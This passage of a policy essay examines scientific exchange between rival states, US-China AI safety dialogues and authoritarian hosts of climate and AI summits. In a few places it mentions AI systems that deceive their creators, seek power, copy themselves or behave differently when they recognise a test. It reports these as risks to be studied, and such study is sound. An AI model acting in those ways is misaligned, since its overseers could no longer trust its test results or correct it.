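In January 1980 the Soviet government exiled the physicist Andrei Sakharov, its best-known dissident, to the closed city of Gorky after he condemned the invasion of Afghanistan. Sakharov was a foreign associate of the US National Academy of Sciences, which in February suspended its joint seminars with the Soviet Academy of Sciences for six months and later extended the suspension. The American academy left individual scientists free to decide whether to travel. Thousands of scientists in other countries also pledged to limit their contacts.

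Sakharov remained in exile in Gorky for almost seven years. The American and Soviet academies of sciences signed a new exchange agreement in 1986, months before Gorbachev telephoned Sakharov in December to say that the exile was over. The Americans had therefore already given up whatever pressure the suspension of exchanges had put on Moscow. Gorbachev had stronger reasons to free Sakharov. He wanted Soviet intellectuals to support his reforms, and the death in prison of another dissident, Anatoly Marchenko, had just caused an outcry abroad.

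The protest may have helped in smaller ways. Although officials would have welcomed Sakharov's expulsion, the Soviet academy never expelled him, perhaps partly because it was concerned about its reputation abroad. His hunger strikes, which scientists abroad publicised, won an exit visa for a relative in 1981 and permission in 1985 for his wife, Elena Bonner, to have heart surgery in the West. But Western governments were also applying pressure over Afghanistan, so nobody can tell how much the US academy's suspension of exchanges added.

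The academy set up a committee on arms control in 1980 that began meeting Soviet scientists the next year, while the suspension was still in force. The academy thus continued conversations that might reduce the risk of nuclear war but withheld the seminars that gave Soviet science prestige. Meanwhile, the US Navy made a similar choice, attending its annual review with the Soviet Navy but cutting back the entertainment.

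### Nuclear laboratories and the Cox Report

American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists began visiting each other's institutions around 1979. In the mid-1990s their laboratories set up a formal programme on arms control and protecting nuclear material from theft. In 1998 they demonstrated a system of locks, sensors and record-keeping in Beijing. Better protection of Chinese plutonium would have made Americans safer too.

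In May 1999 a House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox, a California Republican, published the Cox Report, which alleged that China had stolen design information on seven American nuclear warheads, including the most advanced, and had used contacts between scientists to collect secrets. All nine committee members, from both parties, had approved the report. The laboratory programme ended that year.

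At least one leak happened through scientific contact. Peter Lee, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, pleaded guilty in 1997 to revealing classified laser fusion research during a 1985 visit to Beijing. American intelligence agencies concluded in April 1999 that espionage had probably sped up China's weapons work. But they also listed conferences, publications, press leaks, declassified documents and China's own research as sources, and said they could not determine how much each had contributed.

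In December 1999, Stanford University scholars including the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky published a critique of the Cox Report, calling its language inflammatory and some of its main allegations poorly supported. Nicholas Rostow, the committee's staff director, replied that the critique contained factual errors. The atmosphere of suspicion had already hurt innocent people and perhaps some research. Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before prosecutors dropped 58 of 59 charges. He pleaded guilty to the remaining charge, mishandling classified data, and the judge apologised for his detention.

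Cox was worried about warhead design secrets, but the formal programme dealt mainly with locks and monitoring. Ending the programme therefore did little to protect those secrets and stopped work that both countries needed.

### The Wolf Amendment

Representative Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican, went further with space research. He objected to both Chinese espionage and China's treatment of dissidents and religious minorities. In 2011 Congress adopted his provision, which forbids NASA to spend money on bilateral activities with China without special permission. Under later versions, the FBI must certify that an exchange will not transfer sensitive technology or involve officials with a direct role in human rights abuses. NASA can still take part in multilateral meetings.

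The ban has not visibly slowed China's space program, which landed a probe on the far side of the Moon in 2019 and finished its own space station in 2022. It may have kept particular secrets safe, but thefts that it prevented would leave no record. There is no sign that it changed how Beijing treats dissidents. It also caused problems for American scientists. In 2013 NASA staff barred Chinese citizens from an astronomy conference in California, and several prominent American astronomers announced a boycott. Wolf said that officials had misread the law, and NASA reversed the decision.

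Exceptions to the US ban on NASA cooperating with China have worked better than the ban itself. In 2021, NASA obtained Chinese data on the orbit of a spacecraft around Mars to assess the risk of a collision. The data were narrow, useful to both countries and of little military value.

### How much AI safety research the two countries share

American and Chinese scientists work together on AI far more than their governments do. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers and was still ahead when they wrote in 2025. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

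The United States and China each publish a great deal of AI safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, counts English-language safety articles and credits a country with any article that has at least one author from there. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles for the United States from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the world total, and 6,772 for China, or 12%. China's annual output grew 365% over the period, against 66% for the United States. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, a machine-learning model picks out the articles using a very broad definition of safety, and the count omits work published only in Chinese. Safety made up only about 2% of all AI research.

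Joint work between American and Chinese researchers can be uncommon in narrower fields. *Whose fairness?* (2026) mapped research on bias in AI and found that 13 of 389 American papers, about 3%, had Chinese co-authors, compared with 29 that had British ones. The United States is still China's largest partner in technology research overall, but joint work has declined since 2019, according to *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, an analysis by the Australian think tank ASPI. In late 2018, the US Justice Department began its "China Initiative", a campaign against economic espionage that led to charges against several academics. The pandemic followed soon after, so it is hard to tell what caused the decline.

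### The four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish four ways in which joint work on AI safety could backfire:

1. It could make AI more capable everywhere. Training a model on human feedback, for example, makes it both safer and more useful.
2. It could make the rival's AI more capable relative to one's own, which matters most to the country in the lead.
3. It could expose secrets about something other than AI. Researchers who study how well a model could attack a power grid need to know where the grid is weak.
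4. It could give the rival a chance to do harm directly, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They applied these risks to four kinds of joint work and judged verification and protocols the easier ones. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows.

| Joint work | Example | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | A hidden flaw could let one side fake compliance |
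| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Governments may bend the standard to suit themselves |
| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing cluster | A partner may use it to build dangerous models |
| Evaluations | Testing how well a model can hack | The tests may reveal secrets or ways to bring out dangerous abilities |

Verification research suits cooperation between rivals because verification usually confirms a claim instead of discovering something new. An inspector who asks whether a company trained its model on a particular dataset already has the dataset and the model, and needs only a yes or no. Research on such methods seldom improves a model. Joint development also helps because neither government would trust a measuring device that only the other had built. The researchers could publish the code and pay outsiders to look for hidden flaws. Cooperation on hardware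 is more sensitive, since designers may need to know how a rival's chips work and inspectors would see a data centre's security systems.

Protocols record what all the parties already know, so they need not reveal much. But a protocol that only records common practice may not change anyone's behaviour, a complaint Downs and colleagues made about shallow treaties. Bucknall and colleagues assessed the risks of each area of cooperation and left its specific benefits to later work, so their ranking does not show which area is most worth pursuing. Verification looks more worthwhile than protocols once benefits are considered, because governments cannot agree on serious limits without some way to check them.

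Experts who want exchanges to start soon often propose riskier subjects. At a discussion in Washington, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested exchanges on testing for loss of control and on models that behave differently when they recognise a test, according to the Chinese state newspaper China Daily (*Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). Bucknall and colleagues put evaluations like these in the harder group, but both countries need to know how to do them. The risk would depend on whether scientists discussed general methods or a particular model's abilities.

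### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The closest AI equivalent to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings run by the nonprofit Safe AI Forum. Four computer scientists started it in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio in Canada, Stuart Russell in the United States, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

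At the first meeting, in Oxfordshire, the participants called for governments to register advanced models, require independent audits and be able to shut down unsafe systems at once (IDAIS, 2023). The second, in Beijing in March 2024, produced the best-known text. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' account, the participants wanted to prohibit systems that could copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, took part, as did Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet. In Venice that September, the scientists asked states to prepare for emergencies and fund research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they discussed AI systems whose goals differ from their makers'.

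The latest statement, from London in April 2026, is more specific. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reprints it in full. The signatories warned that within a year, groups with few resources would gain some hacking abilities that only states had previously had. They wanted a legal agreement, not just voluntary promises, to test models with dangerous hacking skills before release and delay them if necessary. They also asked companies to remove dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of open-weight models, and governments to require checks on orders for synthetic DNA. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

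No government has adopted a rule that it publicly attributes to these statements. The organisers reported that Chinese officials were enthusiastic about the Beijing red lines. After the Venice meeting, Zhang, a founder of the series, claimed in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as references in making policy, but gave no example there.

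*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) provides the best independent evidence, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. It traces the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, to a small group of scientists who had worried about extreme risks since the late 2010s. When prominent Chinese figures attended the Bletchley summit and signed an international warning about extinction, extreme risks became a more respectable subject for policy in China. Yao and Xue are now prominent in the association.

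This is probably a real but modest effect of scientific contact. Singer and colleagues found that the association mainly represents China abroad. When they wrote, it did not test models itself, and China had no binding safety rules for the most advanced models. They suspected that the government backed the association mostly to gain a place in international discussions, so the exchange may have improved China's standing more than its safety practice.

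Chinese leaders now talk about losing control of AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by an American nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, includes a call for people to be able to "press the stop button" at critical moments. But the Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative said that AI must stay under human control in October 2023, before the scientists published their first statement. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents from around the same period and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. So some of the common ground existed before the dialogues could have created it.

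Companies have not clearly followed the scientists either. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 three months after the London meeting, though the model's hacking skills were far enough below the frontier that the scientists might not have asked for a delay. Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in 2024, but an institute under China's industry ministry organised these, and nobody has shown that the dialogues prompted them.

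Much of the case for such meetings comes from people who run them. Fynn Heide, who now heads the Safe AI Forum, co-wrote *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), which called such meetings a promising way to reduce large risks. Saad Siddiqui, who helped lead both studies of possible American–Chinese cooperation discussed above, also works at the forum. Their arguments may still be right, but an outside evaluation would be more useful than another endorsement.

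### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a shared review of the science, chaired by Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated a member of an advisory panel. More than 100 experts, including Yao and Zhang, contributed and had full discretion over the content.

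Unlike the dialogues, the report sets out evidence and disagreements without recommending particular policies, so nobody can say that a government complied with it. It is useful because it gives officials in rival countries the same account of what AI systems can do, so they can debate policy without first disputing the facts.

In this case a democracy weakened the consensus. The United States had backed the first full edition, but it commented on drafts of the second and then declined to sign, Bengio said in a statement quoted in Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026). Bengio called the step largely symbolic, but it suggests that scientists' agreement has limited power over governments with other priorities. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before a UN meeting on AI governance in 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China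 divide* reports that governments were the only group to put building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

### Can scientists from authoritarian states speak freely?

Chinese scientists can evidently say some things that go beyond their government's policy. Those who signed the London statement endorsed legal limits on releasing open-weight models, although such models are among the Chinese industry's main strengths. But the statement does not mention state surveillance or censorship, subjects that would carry a much greater personal risk for a Chinese signatory. Western organisers may also prefer to leave these subjects out so that the meetings can continue.

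Official influence is easier to see in other settings. In April 2026 China Daily reported on a Chinese group's AI initiative, which described scientific associations as builders of "governance consensus" and repeated Beijing's formula about balancing development and security. The state can also decide who travels. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information.

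Scientists' dependence on the state has an advantage, as it did with the Soviet scientists at Pugwash, because those with access to officials can pass arguments on to them. Singer and colleagues describe academics as main channels for policy ideas in China. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the Washington discussion that a "green light from the top" matters for AI talks with China. A wholly independent Chinese scientist might speak more frankly abroad but have no influence on the Chinese government.

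Foreigners can ask these scientists to explain a technical danger, help design a measuring device or report what officials are worried about, and others can check most of that. But the scientists are poor witnesses to whether a Chinese laboratory has hidden an accident or broken an agreement, because they could lose their careers or their freedom for answering honestly.

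## Authoritarian governments as hosts of international meetings

Chinese scientists remain under their government's power when they attend a meeting in Oxfordshire or Venice. When an authoritarian government hosts the meeting, the foreign participants are under its power too, at least for a few days. A government that attends a meeting gets a seat and a turn to speak, but the host also issues the visas, polices the streets, usually chairs the talks, and gets pictures of foreign leaders arriving.

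The annual UN climate conferences, known as COPs, offer the best evidence on hosting, because four of the five since 2022 took place in countries that V-Dem rates as autocracies. The UN limits the host's control by using its own guards to police the negotiating area, called the Blue Zone, and its own staff to accredit delegates and observers. But the host polices everything outside that area and supplies the conference president, who decides which governments to consult and when to release drafts, and who declares decisions adopted. In Dubai in 2023, Sultan Al Jaber declared the main decision adopted before the small island states' negotiators had entered the room. In Baku a year later, Mukhtar Babayev declared the main finance decision adopted before India, which objected to it, could speak.

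### Arrests and limits on protest

Egypt hosted the 2022 conference in Sharm el-Sheikh, a Red Sea resort far from Cairo. Opponents of the government had called for protests across the country on 11 November, during the talks, and police arrested hundreds of people in the weeks before. They also briefly detained Ajit Rajagopal, an Indian activist who was walking from Cairo to the conference. President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi had been pardoning political prisoners since April, but human rights groups counted about twice as many new political detentions as releases.

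The most famous prisoner was Alaa Abd el-Fattah, a British-Egyptian writer serving five years for sharing a Facebook post about torture. He had lived on about 100 calories a day since April. On 1 November he stopped eating, and on 6 November, as the conference opened, he stopped drinking water. His sister Sanaa Seif campaigned inside the conference, and Sunak, the new British prime minister, raised the case with Sisi. Abd el-Fattah collapsed and then ended the strike. He stayed in prison until Sisi pardoned him in September 2025, nearly three years later, after his mother had held a long hunger strike. The conference made his case known around the world, but it is unclear how much that contributed to the pardon.

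The United Arab Emirates had jailed most of its prominent critics years before it hosted COP28, so it had fewer left to arrest. Demonstrators could gather in the conference's Blue Zone with UN permission, but the Associated Press reported that shortly before one protest they had to fold over the parts of their signs that named Emirati prisoners. On 7 December 2023, during the conference, a court in Abu Dhabi opened a mass trial of more than 80 dissidents, many of them already in prison. It sentenced 43 of them to life in prison the following July.

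Azerbaijan arrested critics before and after the conference it hosted in November 2024. In April, police detained Anar Mammadli, an election observer who had recently helped found a climate justice group. Within two weeks after the delegates left, they arrested several journalists who worked with Meydan TV, an independent outlet based in Berlin.

Turkish campaigners hoped the November 2026 conference in Antalya would give them a rare chance to be heard, according to eNCA's *For Turkish NGOs, COP31 offers rare space for action* (2026). The government did little to encourage them. In April, Human Rights Watch (2026) criticised the detention of Esra Işık, who opposed a coal mine and faced up to seven years in prison for allegedly insulting and resisting an official. Amnesty International's *COP31 in der Türkei* (2026) reported more than 100 arrests and 1,000 blocked accounts shortly before the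 conference. The head of Türkiye's climate agency would not guarantee the safety of protests outside the UN's area, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom, a group of exiled Turkish journalists. Inside that area, UN and Turkish media staff together admitted only a small press pool to the leaders' hall and kept out most accredited reporters, according to Bianet's *COP31 Liderler Zirvesi akreditasyon kriziyle başladı* (2026).

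Democracies have also detained protesters at these conferences. Danish police detained more than 900 people in a single day in Copenhagen in 2009. In 2015 France banned marches in Paris after the November terrorist attacks and put a number of climate activists under house arrest. But Danish courts later ruled the mass detentions unlawful and awarded compensation, which Mammadli is unlikely to get from a court in Baku.

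### Presidents with oil to sell

Al Jaber ran ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, while presiding over the Dubai conference. Three days before it opened, the BBC and the Centre for Climate Reporting published leaked briefing notes that his staff had prepared for meetings with foreign governments. The notes on China included a proposal that ADNOC and Chinese partners jointly evaluate gas projects in Mozambique, Canada and Australia. The notes on Colombia included an offer of ADNOC's help in developing Colombia's oil and gas. Al Jaber denied using the notes, and they are not a record of what he said in the meetings, but the BBC found that at least one government had followed up on a commercial discussion.

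In Azerbaijan, Babayev had worked at the state oil company, SOCAR, for more than two decades before becoming environment minister. The conference's chief executive, Elnur Soltanov, offered to help a supposed investor discuss oil and gas deals with SOCAR. The investor was actually a member of the campaign group Global Witness, which filmed the call. Sameh Shoukry, the Egyptian foreign minister who presided over the 2022 talks, had no such personal tie to the oil and gas industry, though Egypt was trying to sell more gas to Europe at the time.

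Some hosts with an interest in fossil fuels are democracies. During the 2013 conference in Warsaw, Poland's prime minister dismissed the environment minister who was presiding and gave the successor the job of speeding up shale gas. Brazil licensed exploratory drilling near the mouth of the Amazon weeks before it hosted the 2025 conference in Belém. Democratic hosts at least face a domestic press that can investigate them, whereas foreign journalists and campaigners uncovered the Emirati notes and Soltanov's offer.

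### What the conferences agreed

Some of the best and worst results came under each kind of government.

| Conference | Host | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen 2009 | Democracy | No agreement; delegates only "took note" of an accord between some leaders |
| Paris 2015 | Democracy | The Paris Agreement |
| Madrid 2019 | Democracy (Chile presided) | No deal on carbon markets |
| Glasgow 2021 | Democracy | A promise to phase down coal power that lacks carbon capture |
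| Sharm el-Sheikh 2022 | Autocracy | A fund for countries that climate disasters have damaged |
| Dubai 2023 | Autocracy | A call to move away from fossil fuels and triple renewable capacity |
| Baku 2024 | Autocracy | A goal of $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035 |
| Belém 2025 | Democracy | More money for adaptation; no plan for ending fossil fuel use |
| Antalya 2026 | Autocracy (Australia led the negotiations) | Many technical decisions; no overall agreement |

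Nine conferences are far too few to measure a host's effect statistically, and nearly 200 governments must reach consensus whichever country presides. Other events often matter more than the host. For example, Americans re-elected Trump a week before the Baku climate talks began, and the United States was widely expected to stop contributing climate finance.

The Dubai decision is the strongest argument for an authoritarian host. For the first time, governments at a COP called for "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". Al Jaber had unusual access to other oil producers and, after the leak, a strong personal reason to avoid failure. But the decision also had other causes. The United States and China had agreed two weeks before the conference to speed up the replacement of coal, oil and gas. The Emirati team's own draft had dropped any call for a phase-out, and the team strengthened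 it only after dozens of governments protested.

The promise was also shallow by the standard Downs and colleagues proposed for treaties. It set no limit for any country, and ADNOC kept its plan to raise its capacity to five million barrels a day by 2027. In Baku the following year, Saudi Arabia resisted repeating the phrase, and the main decisions did not use it.

The finance goal agreed in Baku was $300 billion a year, triple an earlier promise of $100 billion. Developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion, which appears in the final text only as a wider aim for funding from all public and private sources. India's delegate called the result an optical illusion. By many accounts, the Azerbaijani presidency ran the last days of the talks badly, but the size of the offer depended on budgets in Europe, Japan and North America.

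The overall deal at COP31 in Antalya collapsed on 22 November, nearly two days after the scheduled close. The European Union and others rejected it as too weak (Hobson, Jackson and Erkoyun, *COP31 climate talks collapse as EU and others reject deal*, 2026). It was the first such breakdown since Copenhagen (The News International, *COP31 Climate Talks*, 2026). The organisers had proposed a text that did not mention fossil fuels, then added a veiled reference that was too weak to save the deal (The New Indian Express, *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31*, 2026). Panama and several island states also rejected the text.

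Accounts conflict over who was to blame. Sources in the presidency told Hürriyet Daily News (*COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*) that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and that the EU had then objected to wording on trade. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, blames the EU for insisting on a plan that many of those countries had never accepted. It also reports that several groups saw no new drafts and had no consultations for two days, and that one frustrated negotiator suggested that Türkiye take over from Australia. Governments did agree on 36 other items, including rules for the Adaptation Fund. Neither account suggests that the talks failed because Türkiye is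 authoritarian.

The choice of host therefore seems to have little effect on what governments agree to, but more on who can speak safely during the negotiations.

### Repression around Argentina's 1978 World Cup

Police in Egypt and Azerbaijan also arrest critics in ordinary years, so arrests near a conference do not prove that the conference caused them. A better test needs daily records from before, during and after an event. *International Sports Events and Repression in Autocracies* (Scharpf, Gläßel and Edwards, 2022) uses such records for the football World Cup in Argentina, held two years after a military coup. The records come from a truth commission that documented thousands of disappearances and murders after the dictatorship fell in 1983. The paper sorts these cases by date and place to examine what happened in the five host cities. The organisers had chosen those cities in December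 1974, more than a year before the coup, so the junta did not select them for its own security.

The main analysis covers about 500 districts over the 117 days from 1 March 1978 to the final on 25 June, and includes just under 300 recorded acts of repression. In the host cities, repression rose after March, was especially high around six and four weeks before the tournament, and dropped sharply when play began. In other districts it stayed low throughout.

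The junta also shifted from killings towards disappearances, which leave no body for foreign reporters to photograph. According to monthly estimates in Scharpf and colleagues' supplement, disappearances nationwide rose from two a day in March to about three and a half in May, while killings fell from roughly one every two or three days to one every two weeks. The killing figures are less reliable because they rest on only about two dozen deaths.

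The location and timing of the repression fit the same explanation. Scharpf and colleagues mapped where the press would stay using a brochure the organisers had sent to foreign journalists, which listed hotels with rooms reserved for them. The closer a district was to these hotels, the more repression rose before the tournament and fell during it. Before the World Cup, the security forces struck mostly at night and in the early morning. During it, they struck while matches were on and reporters were busy, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Dictatorships use sporting events as a smokescreen for political repression* (2022). In the month after the final, repression in the host cities rose again.

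Scharpf and colleagues think the junta wanted foreign cameras for the publicity but feared that opponents would protest in front of them, so it removed likely protesters before the cameras arrived. They collected records of 266 union and worker protests to test whether dissidents had instead moved to the host cities and provoked a reaction. The protests had not shifted towards the host cities, and the pattern of repression remained after they controlled for the protests and when they left out each host city in turn. The pattern became statistically uncertain in one set of tests that compared cities of similar size without Buenos Aires, so much of the evidence comes from the capital.

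An American embassy cable shows how easily outsiders could misjudge repression in Argentina from what they saw during the 1978 World Cup. On 21 June, four days before the final, the embassy in Buenos Aires credited the tournament with fewer arrests and more releases of prisoners. Unredacted (2009), the blog of an American archive of declassified documents, published the cable as evidence of a "less repressive atmosphere". The embassy was apparently right about June, but a visitor who came only for the football would have missed the round-ups in May and July.

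Findings from one tournament under an exceptionally violent junta may not apply elsewhere, but Scharpf and colleagues also found that repression tends to rise in the year before Africa Cup of Nations tournaments, including those since 1991. *Why Hosting the World Cup May Have Worsened Human Rights Abuses* (Edwards, Gläßel and Scharpf, 2022) extended the argument to Qatar. The arrests before the climate conference in Sharm el-Sheikh and after the one in Baku had similar timing, though nobody has counted arrests day by day around a climate conference. If the pattern holds, human rights monitors who arrive and leave with the delegates will be there during the weeks when repression is lowest.

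The same researchers surveyed more than 2,000 Germans just before and just after the 2022 World Cup opened to test whether it improved Qatar's image. *What do dictatorships get from hosting sports events?*, on The Journal of Politics Blog, reports that opinions of the monarchy hardly changed, though respondents thought slightly better of the situation of women in Qatar. They also became warmer towards the Arab world and more critical of German media coverage. The survey covered one country and a few days, so it cannot detect slower changes. But it suggests that a host may gain less international standing than it pays for, and that some of the gain may come from foreigners' irritation with their own journalists.

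### Whether hosting has brought reform

Defenders of authoritarian hosts often cite Seoul. In June 1987, about 15 months before the city was due to hold the Olympics, huge crowds demanded direct presidential elections. The military-backed government considered sending in troops, then gave way, and South Korea has remained a democracy apart from a brief declaration of martial law in 2024. The country might have lost the Games if the government had cracked down. But American officials were also warning against martial law, and the protests had spread to the middle class. Meanwhile the authorities cleared many poor neighbourhoods to prepare the city.

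Qatar's labour reforms before the 2022 World Cup are a more recent case. In 2014, trade unionists filed a complaint about forced labour with the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. Qatar agreed to a programme of changes in 2017, and by 2021 it had introduced a minimum wage and abolished the rule that let employers stop migrant workers from changing jobs. Enforcement was patchy, and workers still struggled to recover unpaid wages, but the new laws remained in force after the tournament. Scrutiny of the World Cup made the reforms more likely, and the formal complaint specified what Qatar had to change.

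Gorbachev's wish to host a human rights conference in Moscow worked in much the same way. Western governments used it to press for the release of prisoners. In each case the government badly wanted to host the event, and outsiders or its own citizens made specific demands before it began. Nothing comparable followed the climate conferences in Egypt, the Emirates and Azerbaijan.

### Riyadh and Shanghai

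Authoritarian governments already host large meetings on AI. In September 2026 Saudi Arabia held the fourth Global Forum on the Ethics of AI with UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. The Saudi Data and AI Authority hosted it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Delegations Arrive in Riyadh for UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics* (2026). In 2021 UNESCO's members, including Saudi Arabia, adopted a recommendation that opposes using AI for mass surveillance. The Saudi authority includes a national data centre that once belonged to the interior ministry, which runs the police. The forum therefore shared some of the problem with Libya's chairmanship of the UN Commission on Human Rights, because the host's conduct bears directly on the subject of the meeting.

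The UN's Internet Governance Forum, an annual discussion with no power to make rules, met in Riyadh in December 2024. In 2023, a Saudi court sentenced Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, to death over social media posts and YouTube activity. After an appeal, he received 30 years in prison instead, less than three months before the forum. Saudi critics of the country's internet policy therefore had good reason not to attend in person. The government also used the forum to announce its own "Riyadh Declaration" on AI, which participants had not negotiated.

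China has held the World AI Conference in Shanghai every year since 2018. The conference combines a trade fair with diplomacy, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang used it to propose a World AI Cooperation Organization. Brookings noted after the meetings of summer 2026 that China wants to build alternative institutions for governing AI. An annual event on its own territory gives it a regular place to recruit members. In November 2026 China hosted the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen. These meetings seem unlikely to cause a wave of arrests like Argentina's, because few Chinese dissidents could use a technology fair to organise a protest. Any gain for China is more likely to be in international standing.

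### The AI summits in Geneva and the Emirates

Switzerland will host the next summit in the series that began at Bletchley, in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Organisers have named the United Arab Emirates as host for 2028. Both choices became public at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, called the Emirates a partner for Geneva and said that the summit would concentrate on international law, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. The Emirati state news agency called the country a co-chair, in a report that Sharjah 24 published as *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026).

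The Emirates will be the first closed autocracy to host a summit in this series, since India, however it is rated, holds elections that opposition parties can win. Co-chairing would also give the Emirati government a say in the agenda a year before its own summit. India likewise co-chaired the Paris summit in 2025 before hosting in New Delhi.

An AI summit gives its host more control than a climate conference does. It has no UN-guarded Blue Zone and no treaty that entitles every country to attend. Britain decided in 2023 which sessions China could join, and the Emirates could make similar decisions in 2028 about governments, companies and campaigners. Other governments can still refuse to sign the summit's statement.

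The Emirati government also has a stake in the industry. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, chairs G42, which is building a giant computing cluster in Abu Dhabi with American partners. Britain and France also have AI companies to promote, but neither country's national security adviser chairs one. If the summit discussed how to protect computing clusters from theft, or who may rent them, the host would have an interest in the answer, much as ADNOC did in 2023. Al Jaber's record suggests that such a host may still deliver a text that others welcome, particularly if the text requires little of the host.

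Visitors would also face risks they would not face in Geneva. In November 2018 an Emirati court sentenced Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student who had been researching the country's security policy, to life in prison for spying. The UAE pardoned him five days later, after Britain protested. Someone who studies Emirati surveillance would have to weigh that case before accepting an invitation to an AI summit in Abu Dhabi or Dubai, even though their research would be directly relevant to it.

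## Authoritarian influence on the wording of international rules

The text agreed at a meeting may guide officials for decades after the host's control over the meeting has ended. Governments that help write the text can change what its words mean, and this problem is separate from any prestige they gain. A Chinese delegation that was never photographed could still move the definition of "safe" AI towards AI that does not criticise the Communist Party.

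### What China means by AI safety

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued interim rules for companies that offer generative AI to the public. Article 4 requires these companies to uphold "core socialist values" and bans output that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. It also requires them to prevent discrimination, protect privacy and make their systems more accurate, requirements that could also appear in a European law.

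TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, turned these rules into tests in February 2024. Its standard lists 31 risks, starting with violations of core socialist values. Companies must keep at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. The standard also covers models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make biological weapons. That September, the committee's AI Safety Governance Framework described a future risk of AI seeking power and "attempting to seize control from humans". It also listed the use of AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs as a risk.

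The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials also use it for political stability. A Chinese regulator can therefore treat an AI model that writes a recipe for a virus and one that writes an essay on the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square as the same kind of failure, while a British tester would call only the first a safety failure.

Democratic and authoritarian governments' meanings of "AI safety" overlap most where the harm is physical or the government itself could be a victim, as with engineered diseases, cyberattacks and loss of control. Participants in a discussion that Brookings summarised noted that Chinese AI law contains the same categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk as the international scientific reports. But they disagreed on whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risks seriously before seeing evidence of AI as capable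 as people. If a joint text promised only "safe and trustworthy AI", Beijing could count its censorship tests as compliance and cite the text when foreigners complained. A promise to test whether models help people make nerve gas would make this much harder.

### Ginsburg's theory of authoritarian international law

Tom Ginsburg, a law professor at the University of Chicago, gave the best-known account of how authoritarian governments influence international law in "Authoritarian International Law?" (2020). He divided international law into three kinds. Pro-democratic law protects, for example, free elections and free speech. Neutral law, the largest category, helps governments of any type do things like trade or share a river. Authoritarian law consists of rules and practices that governments design to keep authoritarian rulers in power or extend their reach, so a treaty is not authoritarian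 merely because a dictatorship signs it.

Democracies have concluded more treaties and brought more international court cases than autocracies, so they have had more influence over existing international law. Ginsburg expected authoritarian governments to gain influence as they grew richer, mostly by adding layers to existing institutions instead of replacing them.

The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's treaties require members to act against terrorism, "separatism" and "extremism". Many extradition treaties let a government refuse to hand over someone wanted for a political offence, but some remove this protection for crimes that a multilateral treaty obliges both countries to punish. By adding separatism and extremism to those crimes, the organisation's members made it easier to send each other's dissidents home. After the 2009 riots in Urumqi, in western China, Kazakhstan and Russia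 extradited suspects and dissidents to China.

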